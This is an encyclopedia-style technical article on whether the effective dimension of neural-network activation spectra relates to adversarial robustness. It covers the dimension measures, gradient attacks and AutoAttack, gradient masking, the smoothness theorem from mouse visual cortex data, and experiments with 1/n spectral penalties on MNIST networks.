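# Effective dimension of learned representations and adversarial robustness

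## What effective dimension and adversarial robustness measure

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to small input changes chosen to make it err. Neural networks with ordinary training have almost none. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one such network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can shift each colour value by about 3% of its range, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers.

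Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations. Over a whole dataset, the activations may vary in many independent directions or only a few, and an effective dimension is a single number that measures how many. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have asked whether this number is related to robustness, and if so, whether networks whose activations vary in more directions are harder or easier to fool. Researchers also use "dimension" for the number of pixels in an input and for properties of a network's parameters, but here it refers to a layer's activations.

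### Representations and their spectra

The representation of an input is the vector of activations that a layer produces for it. A layer of 1,000 units maps each image to 1,000 numbers, or a point in 1,000-dimensional space, so it maps a dataset to a cloud of points. The units of a convolutional layer form one grid per filter, and Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) flatten these grids into a single vector in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. The penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer, is of special interest because a linear read-out computes the class scores from it.

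The covariance matrix summarises the shape of the cloud. With x for the representation and μ for its mean over the dataset, it is

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\right].$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each unit, and every other entry measures how strongly two units vary together. Suppose a layer has two units, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. An image that raises one unit's activation usually raises the other's too, so the cloud of activations is a thin ellipse. The variance is 1.9 along its long axis and 0.1 along its short axis. These variances are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and the eigenvectors point along the axes. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, which is 2 here. A layer of N units has N eigenvalues, which form the layer's eigenspectrum when listed in descending order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N.

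Estimating a layer's spectrum takes many inputs, because a sample of m inputs yields at most m − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, however wide the layer is. A sample that is too small therefore makes any layer look low-dimensional. Nassar and colleagues used batches 1.5 times as large as their widest layer.

The covariance matrix describes how representations vary across images, whereas an attack changes a single image slightly. For a small change δ to the input, the activations change by approximately Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. The covariance spectrum alone does not determine J, so any claim that the spectrum protects a classifier needs a further argument linking the spectrum to J.

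### Four measures of effective dimension

The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective dimension equals N when all N eigenvalues are equal and 1 when a single direction carries all the variance. The largest eigenvalues dominate it because the formula squares each eigenvalue.

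Effective rank rests on entropy. Turn the eigenvalues into shares of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, and take

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to decide which parts of a network to enlarge during training, and credits it to Roy and Vetterli. The measure gives small eigenvalues more weight than the participation ratio does. Applying the formula to the matrix of centred activations instead of its covariance matrix gives a larger number, because the calculation then uses the square roots of the eigenvalues.

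Another common measure is the number of components, taken from the largest eigenvalue down, needed to reach 90% or 95% of the total variance. It is easy to explain but depends on an arbitrary threshold.

The power-law exponent α measures how fast the eigenvalues decay. If the nth eigenvalue is roughly proportional to n^(−α), the spectrum is a straight line of slope −α on logarithmic axes. A larger α means faster decay and a lower effective dimension, and a spectrum with α close to 1 is called a 1/n spectrum. Unlike the other measures, α is not a count of dimensions. It also depends on where the fit begins. In the mouse visual cortex recordings that Nassar and colleagues take as their model, the power law starts only around the tenth eigenvalue, so α does not describe the directions with the most variance.

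None of these four measures depends on the overall scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten makes every eigenvalue a hundred times larger but does not change any of the measures.

These measures can disagree about the same eigenvalues. Four equal eigenvalues, (1, 1, 1, 1), give 4 on the participation ratio, the effective rank and the component count. Whitening, a linear transformation that gives every direction the same variance, produces equal eigenvalues like these. If three of them shrink to give (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the participation ratio falls to 1.3² / 1.03, or about 1.64. The effective rank falls to about 2.2, or about 3.4 if it is computed from the square roots of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue holds 77% of the variance and each of the others 7.7%, so reaching 90% takes three components, but reaching 95% still takes all four. An exponent can't summarize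 these four eigenvalues because they don't follow a power law.

The table adds three exact power laws over 1,000 dimensions.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.64 | 2.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000 values, α = 0.5 | 510 | 787 | 815 | 905 |
| 1,000 values, α = 1 | 34 | 180 | 473 | 688 |
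| 1,000 values, α = 2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6 | 12 |

The row for α = 1 matters most for what follows. Whether a layer with a 1/n spectrum is "high-dimensional" depends partly on the measure used. Its effective dimension is 34 out of 1,000 by the participation ratio and nearly half of the 1,000 by the 90% count.

The participation ratio and the 90% count can rank two layers in opposite orders. For example, one layer might have ten equal eigenvalues, and another might have one eigenvalue of 50 and 500 eigenvalues of 0.1. The participation ratio is 10 for the first layer and about 4 for the second, but the 90% count is 9 for the first and 401 for the second. Two studies of identical networks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about dimension and robustness, and a result is nearly impossible to interpret unless the measure is stated.

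### Attacks and adversarial training

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the image, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing the image entirely. In the definition from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the attacker starts from a correctly classified image x and may choose any valid image z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier assigns z to another class. The difference δ = z − x is then an adversarial perturbation.

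The size of δ is commonly measured by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value, or its ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by that much gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Suitable budgets also differ between datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, nearly every pixel is black or white, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 or 0.3 still leaves the digit legible.

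The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They begin with a linear score, w·x, over n inputs. Nudge each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No single input has moved by more than ε, but the effects add up. For a deep network, FGSM puts the gradient of the loss L in the place of the weights:

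$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

A single attack step with ε = 0.25 caused a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) to misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step with a smaller step size η and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right).$$

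The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes it outside the budget. Attackers often start from a random allowed point and run the procedure several times. Some versions, such as the formula in Nassar and colleagues, add the gradient itself instead of its sign, so a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

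Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Accuracy under random noise or blur is an average-case measure. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) found that an intervention that improved one made the other worse.

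Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\right)\right].$$

For every batch, an attack such as PGD perturbs the images to approximate the inner maximum, and the training step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an earlier version with FGSM on the MNIST network just described, and the network's error on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error stayed between 86% and 91%. Random directions are mostly harmless, so a network learns little from them about the harmful ones.

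### Gradient masking

Robust accuracy counts an image as safe whenever the attack fails, for whatever reason. Every figure is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and a poor attack makes a weak network look strong. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead the attack while adversarial perturbations still exist nearby. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes such a defence as making the perturbation harder to find without removing it.

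In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Attacks designed to get around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

A defender need not intend any of this. Croce and Hein trace one route through the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Its gradient with respect to the input is

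$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where z are the class scores and p the probabilities that the network derives from them. If the network is almost certain of the correct class y, then p_y is near 1, every other pᵢ is near 0, and rounding turns the whole gradient into zeros. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant brings this about without changing a single decision. They attacked a published CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps of PGD and found zeros in nearly every coordinate of the gradient; dividing the scores by a constant before computing the gradient was enough to make the attack work. Methods that reshape a hidden layer are exposed to the same fault, because rescaling the activations in front of a linear read-out also rescales the scores.

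Several checks can expose gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. This check may miss a weak attack, because Croce and Hein show that PGD with a fixed step size can level off early at a poor solution and stay there however long it runs. The paper by Carlini et al. also recommends a transfer attack, which the tester computes on a similar network and applies to the one under test, and a gradient-free attack, which only queries the network's outputs. Both use less information than PGD, so if either succeeds more often, the gradients PGD relies on are unreliable.

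Athalye and colleagues list further warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, random sampling finds adversarial inputs where PGD found none, the attack's success rate does not rise as ε grows, or the success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on ε. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing this checklist is not sufficient, because some networks with masked gradients show none of the signs.

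AutoAttack packages much of this into one procedure with no settings to tune. Croce and Hein combined four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary
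- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published networks. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The variety of attacks matters, since one network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% against the ratio-based one.

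Some of the worst drops in robust accuracy occurred in defences that act on a network's internal geometry, as interventions on the spectrum do. A 2019 defence that restricts the hidden space fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%, and a defence that regularises the Jacobian fell from 15.5% to 0.26%. These results are a good reason to treat a claim about effective dimension as provisional when it rests only on FGSM or a short run of PGD.

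### How much robustness is a lot

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found, with AutoAttack as the default. As of April 2026, the top network for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unperturbed images. It is a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16, and its adversarial training used 300 million synthetic images. The runner-up uses MeanSparse, a module that suppresses small variations of a feature around its mean. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the module, so AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness.

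The best figure on the leaderboard is 73.71%, but it may not be the best reported. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer. The leaderboard does not list this result, and *VanillaBench* (2026) dates all 98 robust networks in this category to between 2018 and 2024.

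Small experiments are more fairly compared with small networks. Ye and colleagues measured 51.70% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, and raised it to 56.94% with their method. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the leaderboard. A method that changes only the spectrum and reaches a few per cent at this budget is far from a working defence, though it may still provide evidence about mechanism.

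### The three positions

Nassar and colleagues argue for spreading variance across many directions. In their MNIST experiments, networks with an approximately 1/n spectrum withstood FGSM and PGD better than unmodified ones. Leavitt and Morcos read earlier work on low-rank weights and representations as support for the opposite view, that variance should be concentrated in few directions. A third possibility is that something else, such as adversarial training, changes both the spectrum and the robustness, in which case altering the spectrum alone would not improve robustness.

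## The smoothness argument for a spectrum near 1/n

The case for spreading variance over many directions began in neuroscience. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice. The eigenspectrum of their responses decayed as a power law with an exponent close to 1. The team proved that a smooth code for complex images cannot have an exponent below about 1, and suggested that the cortex spreads its variance as widely as smoothness permits. Others then asked whether artificial networks are easy to fool because they lack this property.

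### Measuring the cortical spectrum

The mice saw about 2,800 photographs from ImageNet, twice each. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image is shown, so its recorded activity mixes signal (differences between images) with noise (differences between showings). Noise that is independent from neuron to neuron adds variance in every direction, which makes a code look higher-dimensional than it is.

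Stringer and colleagues removed the noise with a method they called cross-validated principal components analysis, or cvPCA. Take one direction in the space of activations, and let a and b be the positions along it of the two responses to the same image, measured from the mean. Each is the same signal s plus its own noise, η or η′. The average of a² is the signal variance plus the noise variance. The average of the product is

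$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[(s+\eta)(s+\eta')] = \mathbb{E}[s^2],$$

because the noise terms are uncorrelated with the signal and with each other. Repeating this for each principal direction gives an estimate of the signal's eigenspectrum. Stringer and colleagues fitted the exponent to the 11th to 500th eigenvalues.

In mice, the exponent of the neural spectrum was 1.04 for natural images and 1.06 for whitened images, which had their power-law structure removed. This suggests that the neurons did not simply inherit their spectrum from the images. The exponent rose to 1.49, 1.65 and 3.51 for stimuli with eight, four and one dimensions. These figures appear in Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur's *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, an unreviewed preprint, written for a Harvard course, which compares the mouse data with artificial networks.

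### The theorem

Let Φ be the code, the function that turns an input s into a vector of activations. Suppose that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold, meaning that d numbers are enough to locate an input among its neighbours. A striped pattern that differs only in the position of its stripes has d = 1, however many pixels it fills. With λₙ for the nth eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of Φ(s), the theorem is

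$$\text{if } \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_s \Phi(s)\|^2\right] < \infty, \text{ then } \lambda_n = o\left(n^{-(1+2/d)}\right).$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the sum of the squared derivatives of all the activations with respect to the input, or the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The expectation averages it over inputs. The symbol o means that λₙ falls strictly faster than n^−(1+2/d), so the product of λₙ and n^(1+2/d) tends to zero as n grows. For an exact power law, this requires α > 1 + 2/d.

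The threshold is 3 for d = 1, 1.5 for d = 4, 1.25 for d = 8 and 1.02 for d = 100. The mouse exponents for simple stimuli all exceeded their thresholds. Natural images are harder to judge because nobody has established their d. An exponent of 1.04 exceeds the threshold only if d is above 50.

The phrase "as n grows" requires an infinite list of eigenvalues, and therefore infinitely many neurons, because N neurons give only N eigenvalues. Applying the theorem to a recording of 10,000 neurons means assuming that the fitted line would continue if experimenters recorded more and more neurons.

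An infinitely wide code whose spectrum decays too slowly has an infinite mean squared derivative. Stringer and colleagues call such a code fractal. It has detail at every scale, and two nearly identical images can have very different representations.

### The one-dimensional case

The result for d = 1 follows from a code built out of waves. Let s be an angle, with all values from 0 to 2π equally likely. For each frequency n = 1, 2, 3, … the code has two units, with activations

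$$n^{-\alpha/2}\cos(ns) \quad\text{and}\quad n^{-\alpha/2}\sin(ns).$$

The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, so the two units have a combined variance of n^(−α). Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the variances of the units are the eigenvalues. Each frequency gives two equal eigenvalues, which changes only the constant in the power law, not α.

Differentiating with respect to s multiplies each wave by its frequency. The squared derivatives of the two units therefore add up to n² · n^(−α), and over all frequencies

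$$\left\|\frac{d\Phi}{ds}\right\|^2 = \sum_n n^{2-\alpha}.$$

The sum of n^(−p) over all positive integers n is finite only if p > 1. Here p = α − 2, so the sum is finite only if α > 3, which is the theorem's threshold for d = 1.

The table gives the mean squared derivative for a finite number of frequencies, after rescaling each code so that its total variance is 1.

| α | 10 frequencies | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
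|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 974 | 67,000 | 5.1 million |
| 2 | 6.5 | 61 | 608 | 6,080 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At α = 4 the value converges to about 1.52. At α = 3 it grows without limit, by about 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the number of frequencies, which is why the theorem requires decay strictly faster than α = 3.

These numbers determine how sensitive the representation is to changes in the angle. After the rescaling, every representation lies at distance 1 from the mean. With 1,000 frequencies, changing the angle by 0.001 moves the representation by about 0.25 if α = 1, but only about 0.0012 if α = 4.

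The same reasoning explains the 2/d in the general threshold. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to k grows as k^d, so the nth wave in order of frequency has a frequency of roughly n^(1/d). Its squared derivative is roughly n^(2/d) times its variance. If the variance falls as n^(−α), the sum of the squared derivatives is finite only if α > 1 + 2/d. This threshold is lower for larger d because when inputs can vary in many ways, a code can have many features before it needs any that change rapidly.

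### A ceiling on dimension

Under the theorem, a differentiable code's spectrum can be steeper than the threshold but not flatter. In the table, smoothness keeps improving as α rises. But a code that gave every image the same representation would be perfectly smooth and still useless, because it could not distinguish one image from another.

Smoothness alone is therefore a reason to use fewer directions. According to Stringer and colleagues, robustness is another, because a code is more robust when neurons' activity is correlated and fills fewer dimensions, although neurons convey the most information when their activity is uncorrelated and fills many. Getting from the theorem to a spectrum near 1/n requires the further premise that a code should use as many directions as smoothness permits, because it can then express more about its inputs. Nassar and colleagues call this balance between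 expressivity and robustness a conjecture and write that the advantages of a spectrum slightly steeper than 1/n are not apparent.

The premise about efficiency is open to doubt. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, point out that the most efficient spectrum depends on noise. They cite Atick and Redlich's result for linear codes, in which the most efficient code whitens an input with little noise, giving a flat spectrum, but averages over a noisy input, giving a spectrum that falls steeply.

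If an artificial network's spectrum is flatter than the threshold, the theorem suggests that making it steeper, which lowers the effective dimension, might make the network more robust. If the spectrum is already steeper than the threshold, the theorem gives no reason to expect that flattening it towards 1/n will improve robustness. Yet when Nassar and colleagues flattened the spectrum of a one-hidden-layer MNIST network in this way, the network became more robust to FGSM and PGD, an improvement the theorem does not explain.

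### From smooth codes to robust classifiers

Stringer and colleagues suggested that networks might be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because their codes are fractal. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on eleven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They passed 3,000 random ImageNet images through each network and fitted the decay exponent to the 10th to 100th eigenvalues of the penultimate layer. In every network the exponent exceeded the smoothness threshold, which they took to be about 1. They relied on the well-known fact that such networks are easy to fool and did not attack these networks themselves. If the fitted exponents are a fair guide, exceeding the threshold is not enough to make a classifier robust.

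A steep spectrum makes a smooth code possible but does not guarantee one, as the wave code shows. In the version above, the waves with the most variance have the lowest frequencies, which is the smoothest possible arrangement for a given list of eigenvalues. Reversing this arrangement in the code with α = 4 and 1,000 frequencies gives the largest variance to frequency 1,000 and the smallest to frequency 1. The eigenvalues and every measure of effective dimension stay the same, but the mean squared derivative rises from 1.5 to about a million, which makes the code extremely sensitive.

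A separate difficulty is that a network with finitely many units and smooth activation functions is always differentiable, whatever its spectrum. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are differentiable except at their kinks, and their slopes are bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expected every convolutional network to meet the theorem's condition trivially, but some of the exponents they measured fell below the threshold. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then showed it the images projected onto their first one, four or eight principal components.

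| Stimuli | Threshold 1 + 2/d | Mouse V1 | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | about 1, if d is large | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Whitened images | about 1, if d is large | 1.06 | 1.51 |
| Eight dimensions | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| Four dimensions | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| One dimension | 3 | 3.51 | 1.20 |

The network's exponent of 1.20 for one-dimensional inputs is far below 3, although the network cannot have an infinite derivative. This does not contradict the theorem, because Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the slope to the 10th to 316th eigenvalues of a layer with 1,000 units, and a slope over a finite range need not match the slope in the infinite limit. For the same reason, a fitted exponent below 1 does not establish that a network's code is fractal.

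They also trained versions of the CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on the covariance between units of the penultimate layer, which pushed α below 1. Under PGD, some of these supposedly fractal networks were more accurate than networks with larger exponents, and some were less accurate. The most accurate had a weak covariance penalty. This evidence is limited to one small architecture and one kind of attack, but it does not support the idea that a network becomes fragile when α falls below 1.

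How much the spectrum constrains a finite layer depends heavily on d. Suppose the inputs vary along 100 independent angles instead of one. There are then 200 waves of the lowest frequency, 1, and 19,800 of the next, √2, so a layer of 1,000 units needs no higher frequencies. With total variance 1, the smallest possible mean squared derivative is about 1.2 for a 1/n spectrum and 1.8 for a perfectly whitened layer. Under the theorem, a flat spectrum is the worst case in the infinite limit, but at this width a whitened code can be nearly as smooth as a 1/n code. Any harm that whitening does to a real network of moderate width must therefore come mainly from the features the network learns.

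The theorem also concerns an average over inputs and counts movement of the representation in every direction, whereas an attacker starts from a single image and looks for a direction that changes the predicted class. A code can have a modest average derivative and still be steep in that direction for most of the images that matter.

### Re-analyses of the cortical spectrum

The claim that the cortex operates close to the ceiling depends largely on the exponent of 1.04, which later work has questioned. *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (2022) points out that Stringer and colleagues fitted a line over a range of eigenvalues chosen beforehand. Noise or too short a range can produce the wrong exponent or make a spectrum look like a power law when it is not.

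Pospisil and Pillow argue that cvPCA is biased. It finds the directions in which the recorded activity varies most, but part of that variation is noise. If noise tilts the first direction away from the one with the most signal, cvPCA underestimates the first eigenvalue and assigns some of its variance to later ones. In their simulations, which were based on the original recordings and had a known spectrum, cvPCA consistently underestimated α.

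Their alternative estimates the average of the eigenvalues, the average of their squares, and so on up to higher powers, without estimating individual directions. The formulas it uses remain unbiased despite noise and a limited number of images. It then searches for a spectrum that reproduces those averages. Applied to the seven original recordings of responses to natural images, this method favoured a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest. cvPCA gave an average exponent of 1.01 on the same recordings.

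Whether this makes the cortical code higher- or lower-dimensional depends on the measure. The participation ratio is 1.68 times what a 1/n spectrum would give, because the first ten directions have similar variances. But reaching 75% of the variance takes 357 directions on average instead of 902, because the rest of the spectrum falls faster than 1/n. The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

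The revised spectrum is still consistent with the theorem. The theorem restricts only the tail, so the shallow start does not matter, and a tail exponent of 1.2 is on the smooth side of the threshold whenever d is above 10. The revision does count against the conjecture if natural images have a large d, because the threshold is then close to 1 and the cortex uses fewer directions than smoothness would allow. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in the images and in the neurons might explain the spectrum without smoothness. The conjecture could still hold if d is about 10, which would put the threshold at about 1.2, but showing this would require an independent measurement of d.

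Other researchers still find a single power law. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, a conference abstract, reports one across more than 1,000 dimensions in both mice and humans, using a different estimator. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) finds a single power law in brain scans over several orders of magnitude, but cautions that its exponents can't be compared directly with the mouse exponents because the estimators differ. In macaques, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* finds an exponent close to 1, though from only 166 neurons. A long, heavy tail therefore looks well supported across species, but the exact exponent in mice is still disputed. The theoretical paper *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites the broken power law as support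 for an exponent that varies along the spectrum.

The revised picture has already led to a different proposal for artificial networks. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They trained one layer at a time, with a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. These networks withstood FGSM and random noise better than a network with ordinary end-to-end training, over a range of strengths. All three hidden layers had broken power-law spectra, with tails that fell faster than those of the ordinary network. Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to this faster decay and to the lower-dimensional representations that emerge in deeper layers, contrary to the case for spreading variance. However, their training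 method changes both the spectrum and the distances between classes, so either change could be responsible. FGSM is also too weak an attack to settle how robust the networks are.

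## Networks trained to have a 1/n spectrum

Nassar and colleagues ran the most direct published test of spreading variance. They trained networks with a loss penalty that pushes a layer's spectrum towards 1/n, then tested them with adversarial attacks. The penalty increased both effective dimension and robustness in a network with one hidden layer. Results for deeper networks were mixed, and two follow-up studies mostly found no advantage for a 1/n spectrum.

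### The spectral penalty

For each layer whose spectrum they wanted to control, they added this term to the classification loss:

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=\tau}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2+\max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right].$$

Here N is the number of units in the layer, λₙ is the nth eigenvalue, γₙ is its target, τ is a cut-off below which the penalty ignores eigenvalues, and β sets the penalty's strength.

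The targets follow a power law, γₙ = κn^(−α), with α = 1 in every experiment. κ is set so that the target equals the actual eigenvalue at the cut-off, n = τ. With τ = 10, the target for the 20th eigenvalue is half the 10th eigenvalue, and the target for the 100th is a tenth of it. Setting α to 1 assumes that d, the number of ways MNIST digits vary, is large enough for the smoothness threshold, 1 + 2/d, to be close to 1. The threshold is above 1 for any finite d, so the theorem would require a slightly steeper target.

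The cut-off of ten comes from the mouse data, where the power law starts at about the tenth eigenvalue. The penalty doesn't constrain the first nine eigenvalues, so it controls effective dimension only loosely. In a layer of 2,000 units, an exact 1/n spectrum has a participation ratio of about 41 and needs about 880 components to reach 90% of the variance. If the first nine eigenvalues become ten times larger, the penalty is still zero, but the participation ratio falls to about 7 and only 69 components are needed to reach 90% of the variance.

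The squared term penalises errors in both directions equally, so an eigenvalue 50% above or below its target adds 0.25. The second term adds a further penalty only when an eigenvalue is too large, which brings the total for the 50% excess to 0.75. Nassar and colleagues included it because a spectrum that decays too slowly implies unbounded gradients in the infinite limit. This extra penalty favours spectra slightly steeper than 1/n. A conference reviewer of the paper asked whether faster decay might be even better, but the published experiments include no other value of α.

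The penalty depends only on ratios of eigenvalues. Doubling every activation doubles the Jacobian but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty does not directly limit how far a small input change can move the representation.

### Estimating the eigenvalues during training

Computing the eigenvalues of a layer with N units takes on the order of N³ operations, which is expensive to repeat for every batch. Nassar and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors once per epoch (one pass through the training data), using the full training set, and store them as the columns of a matrix V. For each batch they then compute the covariance matrix Σ and take the diagonal of

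$$V^\top \Sigma V$$

as an estimate of the eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry is the variance of the batch along one stored direction. The training step adjusts the weights through Σ and treats V as a constant.

The estimate is accurate as long as the stored directions still match the current ones. If training rotates the eigenvectors of the earlier two-unit layer by 45 degrees after V is fixed, for example, the estimated eigenvalues become 1 and 1, while the true ones are 1.9 and 0.1. Outdated directions can only make a spectrum look flatter than it is, so the penalty may correct a steep spectrum too little. A small learning rate, 10⁻⁴, limited this drift, and the spectrum of the finished one-layer network followed 1/n closely.

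The conference's meta-reviewer still wanted evidence on how the stored eigenvectors and the batch size affected the results. The batches had to be larger than the widest layer. A reviewer who read Nassar and colleagues' code reported batches of 1,500 to 3,500 images for the fully connected networks and 6,000 for the convolutional ones. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a batch of 6,000 allows only ten weight updates per epoch.

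### The experiments on MNIST

Nassar and colleagues trained three architectures on MNIST:

- a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1
- a multi-layer perceptron, or fully connected network, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units
- a convolutional network with layers of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units

The one-layer network also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and variance. This helped the spectrum reach 1/n sooner but did not change the robustness of the unpenalised network. The deeper networks used no batch normalisation, dropout or weight decay.

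The networks were trained without adversarial images. The attacks were FGSM and 40-step PGD, both over a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Each result combines three random seeds. The main text shows the best of three penalty strengths (1, 2 and 5), and the appendix shows all three. A reviewer asked what "best" meant. If it meant the highest accuracy under attack on the test images, the main figures are somewhat optimistic.

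The results are curves of accuracy against attack size. The table gives the direction of each effect under FGSM and PGD, compared with the same architecture with ordinary training unless stated otherwise.

| Network | Intervention | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1/n penalty on the hidden layer | Higher |
| Perceptron | 1/n penalty on the last hidden layer | No change |
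| Perceptron | 1/n penalty on all hidden layers | Higher |
| Perceptron | Whitening of the second hidden layer | Lower |
| Perceptron | Whitening of the second layer, 1/n penalty on the last | No better than whitening alone |
| Convolutional | 1/n penalty on the last hidden layer | Higher |
| Convolutional | 1/n penalty on all hidden layers | Higher, by about as much as with the last layer alone |
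| Perceptron and convolutional | Jacobian regularisation | Higher than with the 1/n penalty |

The one-layer network gives the clearest support for the idea that spreading variance across more components improves robustness. With the penalty, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance rose sharply, and the network withstood both attacks better. Nassar and colleagues note that its robustness was still far below the state of the art.

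The perceptron results are harder to reconcile with the claim. Giving the last hidden layer a 1/n spectrum did not improve robustness. Robustness improved only when the penalty covered all three hidden layers, and even then the spectra of the earlier layers moved towards 1/n without reaching it. In the convolutional network, penalising the last layer was enough to improve robustness, and penalising the others added little. The experiments do not explain why the two architectures differ.

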